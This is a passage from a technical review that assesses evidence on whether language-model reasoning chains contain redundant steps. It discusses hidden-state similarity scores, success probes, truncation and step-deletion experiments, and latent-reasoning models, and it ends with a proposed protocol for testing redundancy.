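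A correct early answer doesn't prove that the state contained it, either. In one example from the study, Llama had to split a sample of 45 students in proportion to three year groups. The researchers stopped it after it had written 30% of its solution. It had not yet written any results, but it answered correctly. The calculation is short, though, and the model may have done it after reading the instruction to stop.

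### Did half a chain help at all?

Afzal and colleagues write that stopping midway on AQuA and Cn-k12 still did slightly better than not reasoning. Their table supports this only for Cn-k12, where stopping midway gave 33 correct answers and not reasoning gave 24. With 100 problems, a gap of that size could easily be chance. On AQuA, the counts were 37 and 38.

The paper is inconsistent about AQuA. Its discussion of stopping lists AQuA and Cn-k12 as the collections where later steps didn't help to predict success, but its probe results and an earlier passage list Olympiad and Cn-k12. The accuracy without reasoning on AQuA also differs. An earlier table implies 9.2%, while the stopping experiment gives 38%. The corresponding figures nearly agree for Olympiad (17.7% and 19%) and Cn-k12 (25.6% and 24%). Half a chain helped a great deal on AQuA if the correct baseline is 9.2%, but didn't help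 if it is 38%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Other explanations for the similarity

Several features of the data could have made early and late states less similar on AQuA, even if the model's reasoning developed the same way on all three collections. The study doesn't establish whether any of them had this effect.

Every state in a chain can draw on the question, and Llama's AQuA questions averaged 43 tokens, compared with 68 for Olympiad and 76 for Cn-k12. At the 10% cut, the question's share of the text so far differed only slightly, at about 60% on AQuA, 63% on Olympiad and 70% on Cn-k12. Variety may matter more than length, because AQuA contains only algebra problems, while competitions and school exercises cover many topics. Cui and colleagues showed with random networks that such variety in the inputs can raise similarity scores by itself. The survey by Klabunde and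 colleagues also describes experiments in which CKA and Procrustes scores changed significantly when the inputs came from a different distribution. Scores from the three collections are therefore hard to compare.

The software limited every chain to 512 tokens. Llama's chains averaged 287 tokens on AQuA, 327 on Cn-k12 and 402 on Olympiad, so the limit probably affected Olympiad most and AQuA least. Truncation tends to raise the similarity between early and late states, so this difference would produce the lower similarity on AQuA. It could also help explain the flat probe results on Olympiad. If a chain without an answer counts as a failure, a probe can predict some failures just by detecting problems with long solutions, which it can often do from the question. The paper doesn't report how many chains reached the limit.

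If AQuA chains end in an option letter, that alone would lower the similarity. But Llama's prompts may not have included the options. Its shortest AQuA question has 5 tokens, too few to include five options, so at least some of Llama's token counts must leave them out. Mistral's AQuA questions average 84 tokens, about twice Llama's average. Llama's accuracy without reasoning is also only 9.2%, well below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. If the prompts lacked options, option letters can't explain Llama's result. If only the counts leave them out, the AQuA prompts were longer than the counts indicate, which makes question length a less likely explanation.

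The paper doesn't report a chance level for its SVCCA scores, the truncation rule, or how many directions each matrix kept. Another SVCCA comparison in the paper used 1,000 problems. If this one did too, and truncation kept 200 directions for AQuA and 300 for Olympiad, unrelated matrices would score about 0.39 on AQuA and 0.48 on Olympiad, so a gap of about 0.09 between the datasets could appear without any difference in the reasoning.

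Most of these explanations would be easy to test. Shuffling the rows would give the chance level for each collection, and recomputing the scores without truncated chains would show the effect of the limit. The researchers had also recorded the state at 0% of the text, before any reasoning. If that state was as similar to the final state as the halfway state was, the similarity came from the question.

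### Predicting success or recognising hard questions

A success probe may mostly detect how difficult the question is. Difficulty doesn't change while the model writes, so such a probe would do equally well at every cut, as the Olympiad probe did. The question alone seems to contain much of the information needed to predict success. Given only the Olympiad questions, BERT predicted Llama's success with 69.1% accuracy, most of the way from 50% to the probe's 76.4%.

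According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most studies that predict success from hidden states don't control for problem difficulty. In one study that compared reasoning chains for the same problem, the difference between successes and failures was as small as 0.13 standard deviations.

Hidden states do contain information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested linear probes on states recorded before the model wrote anything. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with how hard people find the problems, but only 0.40–0.64 with how often the model succeeded. For GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, predictions of the success rate got worse as the researchers let the model reason longer. This suggests that the longer a model reasons, the less its starting state determines the outcome.

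*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an experiment that lets us estimate the effect of difficulty. Qwen3-8B tried 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems and solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.84, meaning it would rank a random success above a random failure 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. David takes this as evidence that the model assesses its own chances early.

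However, about 73% of the successes and 18% of the failures were on easy problems. A predictor that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would therefore have an AUC of

0.5 + (0.73 − 0.18)/2 ≈ 0.77.

Within each group, the probe still had an AUC of 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so it did detect something besides the group. Part of this may be difficulty, since the problems within each group weren't equally hard, and part may be length. David also stopped generation at 512 tokens, when 566 of the 1,500 chains were unfinished.

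A better test compares several chains for the same question, but Afzal and colleagues had only one chain per question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a test. Leaving difficulty out of the baseline made the success signal look about three times as large. On a logic task, though, the hidden states still predicted which answers to the same question would be right. The prompt alone added little to what difficulty predicted, but the first tokens of reasoning added more, so some of the information about success appeared only once the model had started to write.

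Success on mathematical questions may be particularly hard to predict from the question alone. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions but did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

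### Reasoning as a trajectory

Sun and colleagues later found clearer differences between early and late states. They recorded the states of Llama-3.1-8B just before each numbered step of its solutions to grade-school problems, and linear probes could predict from these states which step came next. The probes identified step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and steps 3 to 5 almost as accurately in the deeper layers of two of the three versions of the model. They were still at least 84% accurate in the best layers on solutions without numbered steps, so they weren't just detecting the format.

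These step-specific regions don't contradict a high SVCCA score. Suppose that the state at step *k* is

h = x + m_k,

where x depends on the problem and m_k is the same for every problem. If the offsets m_k are far enough apart, a probe can identify the step every time. But centering subtracts m_k from every row, which leaves identical matrices for all the steps and an SVCCA score of 1. The probes of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues, which estimated how far along a chain was, could have relied on such an offset too. SVCCA would fall only if different problems changed in different ways.

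Sun and colleagues did find one such difference, between correct and incorrect solutions. They measured how far the final layer's state moved from one step to the next in the instruction-tuned model:

| Movement | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

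The two groups moved equally far at the start and diverged towards the end. Success was also easier to predict from late states. Averaged over layers, a linear classifier had an AUC of 0.63 with states from the first two or three steps and 0.83 with states from the end. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, so the early states predicted success no better than solution length did. When the researchers balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, the AUC for late states stayed at about 0.85 in the best layer, so length didn't explain the late result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that the length of a chain strongly affects how its geometry should be interpreted, which is why such checks are necessary.

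This is the same model that gave flat results on Olympiad and Cn-k12. Grade-school problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would leave an early probe with less to detect. The model has also usually finished its calculation by the answer marker, so a late probe is applied to completed work. The success signal depended heavily on the task. One classifier's AUC fell from 0.87 on the original problems to 0.73 on harder mathematics, and to 0.60 on the original problems when the layout was left to the model.

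When their classifier predicted a failure, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct it by making the model write another step before answering. This corrected only 26 of the 90 flagged wrong solutions and made 14 correct ones wrong. A classifier can therefore detect a wrong solution from the model's state even if the model can't easily produce the right one.

Another experiment in the study supports the idea that some of the reasoning text is unnecessary. The researchers shifted the model's hidden states along a vector pointing from the middle of a solution towards its end. At low strengths, this shortened the reasoning and changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. The vector didn't come from a similarity score, and the result doesn't identify which steps the model could do without.

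### Probing for the answer itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, trained probes to predict the correct answer rather than whether the model would succeed. Predicting the answer is closer to what the argument for stopping early requires. They turned logic puzzles, long deductions and mathematics problems into true/false and multiple-choice questions, and tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B from different stages of training.

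Before the model wrote anything, the probe on the original pretrained version was right on 60% of the hardest true/false logic puzzles and 65% of the true/false mathematics questions, where guessing gives 50%. On such difficult tasks, the probe's accuracy tended to rise as the reasoning went on, and it was highest for the models trained for reasoning. Accuracy stayed roughly constant on a test of factual knowledge that needed little reasoning.

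On the two easier levels of the deduction task, by contrast, the probe was right every time before the model had written a word. A probe on an untrained network did little better than guessing on the true/false version, so the information came from the trained model, not the probe. This is good evidence of informational redundancy on those problems, for that kind of probe. Writing out the reasoning even tended to make the answer harder to read from the hidden states.

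Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probe's confidence in the correct answer matched what the model eventually wrote. On the hardest true/false questions, the AUC was below 0.6 before the reasoning chain and 0.62–0.90 after it. The correlation between the early and late measurements was at most 0.30, which they interpret as a fundamental change in the model's representations. But they seem to have correlated the probe's confidence, not the hidden states, so the SVCCA score could still be high.

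They then replaced the chain to see what caused the change. A row of dots as long as the original chain didn't improve the probe's accuracy, and neither did reasoning about an unrelated problem or repeating the question up to five times. When the instruction-tuned model read a chain from another version of Qwen, its probe accuracy was closer to that version's than to its own accuracy with its original chain. The chain's content therefore mattered more than the extra computation or the differences between the models.

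## Removing reasoning steps to test redundancy

Researchers test whether a reasoning step is removable by cutting the chain short, deleting steps, or altering a step's text or hidden states. A probe for the answer is useful alongside these tests because it shows how well the answer can be predicted at a given point in the chain.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain and force an answer | The model can do without the rest of the chain | The model may finish the calculation after the cut |
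| Delete one step and keep the others | The step is unnecessary while the others remain | Another step may repeat its content |
| Alter a step, or swap in hidden states from another problem | The answer depends on that step | Copies of the same information elsewhere can hide the effect |
| Train a probe for the answer | A reader could predict the answer from that state | The model may not use what the probe reads |

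### Cutting off the end of a chain

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* defines redundancy as the share of steps at the end of a chain that the model doesn't need. The researchers gave a model the question and the first *k* steps of its own chain, inserted the marker that ends its thinking, and asked for the answer. If k* is the smallest *k*, starting from 1, that gives the correct answer in a chain of N steps, then

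redundancy = 1 − k*/N.

The experiment used four reasoning models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The models were DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on its reasoning chains (R1-Distill-7B), and two from Alibaba. The analysis included only the 1,880 chains, out of 2,520, that ended in a correct answer.

| Model | Redundancy, GSM8K | Redundancy, MATH-500 | MATH-500, hardest level | Mean steps needed, easiest → hardest level |
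|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.9% | 1.6 → 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 1.1 → 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 46.1% | 4.5 → 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 1.0 → 30.5 |

In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough to determine the answer in at least half of the chains. One chain about the domain of log x² had 86 steps, although the first was enough. A chain that converted a number to another base, however, needed all 45 of its steps.

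These percentages probably overstate how much reasoning a model could skip. Finding k* requires the answer key, and the search stops at the first correct answer even if the next cut would give a wrong one. If every forced answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, 67% of chains would produce a correct answer within five tries. In a separate test on MATH-500, a judge needed at least half of a chain to be right 75–85% of the time.

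The measure also depends on how much a model writes. R1-Distill-7B averaged 5.5 steps on GSM8K, so it could score at most about 82% even if the first step were always enough. QwQ-32B averaged 23 steps and could reach about 96%. Because *k* starts at 1, the test also doesn't distinguish problems where the first step helped from problems the model could have solved without reasoning.

Redundancy fell to 31–60% when GPT-4o mini received the same partial chains. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking's chains on MATH-500, it fell from 90.9% to 31.0%. The opening steps were apparently enough for a model that could do the rest itself, but they were seldom enough for GPT-4o mini.

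It is hard to skip unnecessary steps without knowing the correct answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended in the same number cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats intermediate results before its final calculation.

The paper also claims to prove that long chains are inevitable when training rewards only correct answers. In its mathematical setup, a problem requires *K* successful moves and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The theorem states that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal. This is wrong as written, because a strategy that tries until the *K*-th success and then stops always succeeds, after *K*/*p* attempts on average. The theorem needs the assumption that the model can't tell when it has succeeded. Another attempt then always raises the chance of success slightly, which is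 a plausible explanation for long stretches of checking.

### Early answers on harder problems

A forced answer can be correct simply because the chain has already stated it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, checked for this. They cut the chains of three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 at regular intervals, using grade-school problems and the much harder AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 11 languages. If a(r) is the accuracy after a fraction *r* of the chain, and g(r) is the share of those correct answers that the text already contains, their score is

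∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr.

These are the results for English:

| Model size | Grade school: mean accuracy over all cuts | Grade school: score | AIME: mean accuracy over all cuts | AIME: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 14 billion | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 32 billion | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Some of the drop is unavoidable, since the score can't exceed the accuracy. But the ratio of score to accuracy also fell, from 71–75% on grade-school problems to 30–33% on AIME. On the harder problems, most correct early answers came after the model had written the answer down.

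Scores also varied by language. On translations of the same grade-school problems, the smallest model scored 0.38 in English and only 0.08 in Swahili. Liu and colleagues also found signs of partial memorisation, which can produce early answers without reasoning. They think it doesn't explain the whole effect in widely used languages, though.

### ThinkLess: from similar states to no reasoning

In *ThinkLess*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) inferred redundancy from similarity. They inserted the end-of-thinking marker after every 16 tokens of a reasoning chain from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and recorded the marker's hidden state in the last layer. States at neighbouring insertion points had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and the states became steadily more similar to the final one. They concluded that each segment added little and that the model had worked out most of the useful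 content early.

A cosine similarity of 0.9 between the states at two cuts doesn't show that the reasoning steps between them are redundant. The marker token is the same at every cut, and the model is about to begin an answer each time, so the states are likely to share a large constant part. If that part were three times as long as the part that varies, the cosine would be about 0.9 even if the varying parts were unrelated. Comparing the states at markers from different problems would give a baseline.

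The accuracy results don't test the similarity claim directly either. The ThinkLess method inserts the marker at the start, so the model writes no chain. It also adds a short instruction about the answer's format. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the full chain and then with ThinkLess. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

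| Test | Distilled Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 → 88.4 | 92.1 → 92.5 | 79.4 → 78.9 |
| MMLU | 60.9 → 57.1 | 81.4 → 76.4 | 64.1 → 60.3 |
| BBH | 69.3 → 65.3 | 83.8 → 78.4 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| GPQA | 30.8 → 40.9 | 41.9 → 45.0 | 25.8 → 31.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that average accuracy stayed about the same, but gains on GPQA offset losses elsewhere. Without GPQA, the averages fall by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The GPQA gains may also have little to do with redundant reasoning. Full responses on GPQA averaged 5,200–6,100 tokens under a limit of about 8,000, so many probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

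The models also kept writing after the marker. On GSM8K, they produced 235–261 tokens with ThinkLess, roughly half as many as with the full chain. That is enough for a worked solution, so the reasoning may have moved into the answer.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues cut chains at different points on BBH. Accuracy fell after early cuts and recovered as the cut moved later. They attribute the fall to badly formatted answers, and correcting the format by hand restored much of the lost accuracy. But formatting doesn't seem to explain all the losses in the main results. On BBH, the distilled Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.0% without the formatting instruction and 65.3% with it, still 4 points below its score with the full chain.

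ThinkLess therefore supports the narrower claim that these models can solve grade-school problems about as well without a separate thinking phase. It doesn't show that their early and late states contain the same information.

### Deleting individual steps

Deleting one step from a finished reasoning chain rarely changes the answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, only 205 of 11,549 such deletions (1.8%) changed it, and none of the 698 deletions for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K did. But the rest of the chain stays in place, usually including its conclusion. The last 5% of a QwQ-32B chain was always enough for the correct answer, probably because the model only had to copy it. These deletions are therefore weak evidence about which steps the model needed to reach its conclusion.

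Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose a chain for A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 contains "B = 5" and later the check "3 + 2 = 5, so B = 5". Deleting either step leaves the other, so the test classifies both as unnecessary, even though deleting both may make the answer wrong.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, took precautions against these problems. They kept only competition problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. They removed steps that stated the answer or were sufficient by themselves, and dropped everything after the point where the chain became sufficient. Then they deleted further steps one at a time, as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was something the model might plausibly have written.

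Across five models and two problem sets, the steps left after deletion made up only 18–31% of the shortened chain. This is the strongest evidence here that much written reasoning is removable, because the models did need some reasoning on these problems. The order of deletion made little difference. Nikankin and colleagues used the model's gradients to rank steps by how strongly they influenced later ones, but trying deletions in random order still left only 22–33%.

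Probes trained on a step's hidden states predicted whether the step was removable with at least 80% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text and 50% for guessing. The states therefore contain information about a step's importance before the model has written the steps that depend on it. A similarity score doesn't extract that information, because it is computed without labels for which steps matter.

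In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) looked for small sets of steps that preserve the model's original answer, correct or not. They started from chains of about ten steps and repeatedly deleted the step that seemed to matter least. On average, they could remove 46% of the steps, and the shortened chains gave the original answer in 86% of cases. One would expect 100%, because the procedure accepts only deletions that preserve the answer. The gap may come from running the model again on the shortened chain.

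They compared careful selection of the steps to remove with random selection, a baseline that many deletion studies lack. When they removed 40% of the steps, careful selection preserved 84% of answers and random selection preserved 57%. The share of steps that could be removed was smaller on harder tasks, at 34–47% on AIME compared with 51–61% on GSM8K. It was also smaller when they treated each paragraph as a step (33%) than when they treated each sentence as one (51%).

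### Steps that models write but do not use

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered steps instead of deleting them. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, asked for an answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

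score = ½ ( |change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered| )

The second measurement accounts for repeated results. Zhao and colleagues explain that a step can be one of two alternative routes to the answer, so altering it has no effect while the other route is intact. In the example above, altering the check on B might change nothing while the earlier "B = 5" is intact. If "B = 5" is corrupted, a correct check might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.7. The score averages the two effects, giving (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, while a test that only altered the check would give 0.

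Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps largely preserved its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its chains fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of a third, not the 66% stated in the paper.

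A step with a low score may still be useful. The model has to answer right after the step, so a plan that doesn't help until ten steps later may have no measurable effect. The deletion results partly address this objection, since most low-scoring steps were also removable.

Whether a model uses a written step also depends on the step's hidden states. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference between the states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added it to the states of steps that contained wrong numbers and that the model had not been using. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made 55% of correct answers wrong on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same length. A change along a single direction can therefore determine whether the model uses a step, but it would barely affect an SVCCA score averaged over hundreds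 of directions.

### Results worked out during writing

Even when reasoning steps can be removed, the model may not have known the answer before it started writing them. Kudo and colleagues used probes on arithmetic problems and could reliably read the calculated results only once the reasoning chain had begun. This was also true of problems with three calculations, where each result usually became readable a few tokens before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it. Probe accuracy for an irrelevant variable never exceeded 44%, so the model apparently didn't calculate values it didn't need.

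To test which states the model used, they then replaced the hidden states of one equation, four layers at a time, with states from a problem with different numbers, and checked whether the output changed to fit the other problem. Swapping states in the chain often changed the final answer, but swapping states in the question had little effect. To write "B = 5", Qwen2.5-7B relied on the equation "B = 2 + 3" just before it in the chain and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. Other model families depended somewhat more on the question.

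The original chain text stayed in place during these swaps, so the model could still read the numbers there. The experiment shows where the model gets its information when a chain is available, but not that it would fail without one.

These results are compatible with the deletion studies. A long chain can contain many restatements and checks that a model can do without, as well as results that later steps depend on. An average redundancy figure therefore doesn't show which steps an engineer can safely remove.

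### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some models replace written steps with hidden vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two of them in a common form. If x is the question and e₁, …, e_t are the vectors so far, then

h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t) and e_{t+1} = g(h_t),

where F is the transformer, h_t is its last hidden state, and g either passes that state on unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of vectors, the model writes its answer. Coconut learns this gradually, as its training replaces more and more of the written chain with vectors. CODI learns by self-distillation, which compresses written reasoning into vectors.

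Latent reasoning vectors have no text to read or delete, so an obvious first test is to compare them with the states of written steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* makes this comparison, then alters the vectors to see whether the output changes predictably. The second test is necessary because training doesn't specify what each vector should contain.

A high CKA score between the second vector and the second written step could reflect only the question they share. In that case, the vector would resemble every written step about equally, so it helps to compare each vector with all the steps and check whether matching pairs score higher. Even a clear match would only be a correlation. To test whether the model uses the second vector, a researcher could replace it with the second vector from another problem. If the model does use it, the answer should change to fit the other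 problem's intermediate result.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened on the vectors of Coconut and CODI one at a time. It found that different stages had different functions, whereas vectors that simply provided extra computation should all have much the same role. A vector's influence could also skip over its neighbours. The study found a persistent gap between the model's output, which leaned towards an answer early, and its internal representation, which settled on one later. Early and late vectors can therefore have low similarity even when the output favours an answer early, and that early lean doesn't show that the remaining vectors are unnecessary.

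### Where similarity and intervention disagree

Similarity has been a good guide to removability in some cases and a poor one in others:

| Case | Similarity | Intervention | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of layers in oversized image networks | High CKA | Deleting pieces of the block hardly changed accuracy | Yes |
| Late loops of Huginn | Little change in the state from loop to loop | Stopping early cost no measurable accuracy | Yes |
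| Llama-3.1-8B on Olympiad problems (Afzal and colleagues) | Early and late states more alike than on AQuA | Stopping halfway usually changed the answer | No |
| Distilled reasoning models (Li and colleagues) | Cosine of about 0.9 between neighbouring cuts | Omitting the chain lowered MMLU accuracy in all three models | No |
| Removed and retained steps (Chowdhury and Manocha) | Cosine of only 0.49 between their average states | The removed steps were mostly unnecessary | No |

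In the two cases of agreement, layers or loops either leave the state nearly unchanged or repeat one dominant direction in a network larger than its task requires. Written reasoning is different because the model can reread every token it writes. The text of a step can therefore affect the answer even if the step hardly changes the state at the next cut. A step can also change the state a great deal, for instance by introducing a new topic, without affecting the answer.

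### A protocol for testing redundancy

A researcher can combine these methods by using similarity to find reasoning steps that may be redundant, then removing those steps to test whether they are. The researcher should divide the problems into two sets at the start. The first set is for choosing the layer and the cut and for training probes, and the second is for the final tests, so that a lucky choice of cut can't inflate the result.

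The example reports below use invented numbers for a model that solves one-digit arithmetic problems with a written chain.

| Stage | What to do | Example report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find candidates | Compare hidden states at several cuts with the final state | "SVCCA between the halfway and final states was 0.82 on 2,000 problems. Each matrix kept 100 directions (99% of variance)." |
| 2. Find the chance level | Shuffle the rows, and also compare the state at the end of the question with the final state | "Shuffled rows scored 0.19 on average. The state at the end of the question scored 0.74, so most of the similarity was present before any reasoning." |
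| 3. Probe for the answer | Train one probe on the early state and another on both states, then test them on new problems | "The early probe was right on 71% of held-out problems. Adding the late state reduced its average surprise from 1.1 bits to 0.1." |
| 4. Remove the later steps | Cut the chain, force an answer, and compare with the full chain and with no chain | "On 1,000 held-out problems, accuracy was 97% with the full chain, 68% with the first half and 31% with no chain. The first half already stated the answer in 4% of problems." |

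In this example, the second half of the chain gives the probe new information and can't be removed without a loss, despite the score of 0.82. If the third stage had shown no gain but the fourth had still shown a loss, the early state would contain the answer in a form that the model couldn't yet use. If the third had shown a gain and the fourth no loss, the model could probably finish the calculation after the cut. In that case, the report should give the number of tokens the model wrote after the cut, because a long answer can replace the deleted reasoning.

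In the fourth stage, the researcher should test steps in the middle of a chain by deleting them, along with any later statement of their results, and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random steps. The researcher should also decide in advance the largest drop at which the steps would still count as removable. If shortening the chain changes whether the answer is right in 4% of problems, measuring the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 problems. With 100 problems, the margin of error would be about four points, too wide to distinguish a harmless deletion from one that loses several correct answers in every hundred.
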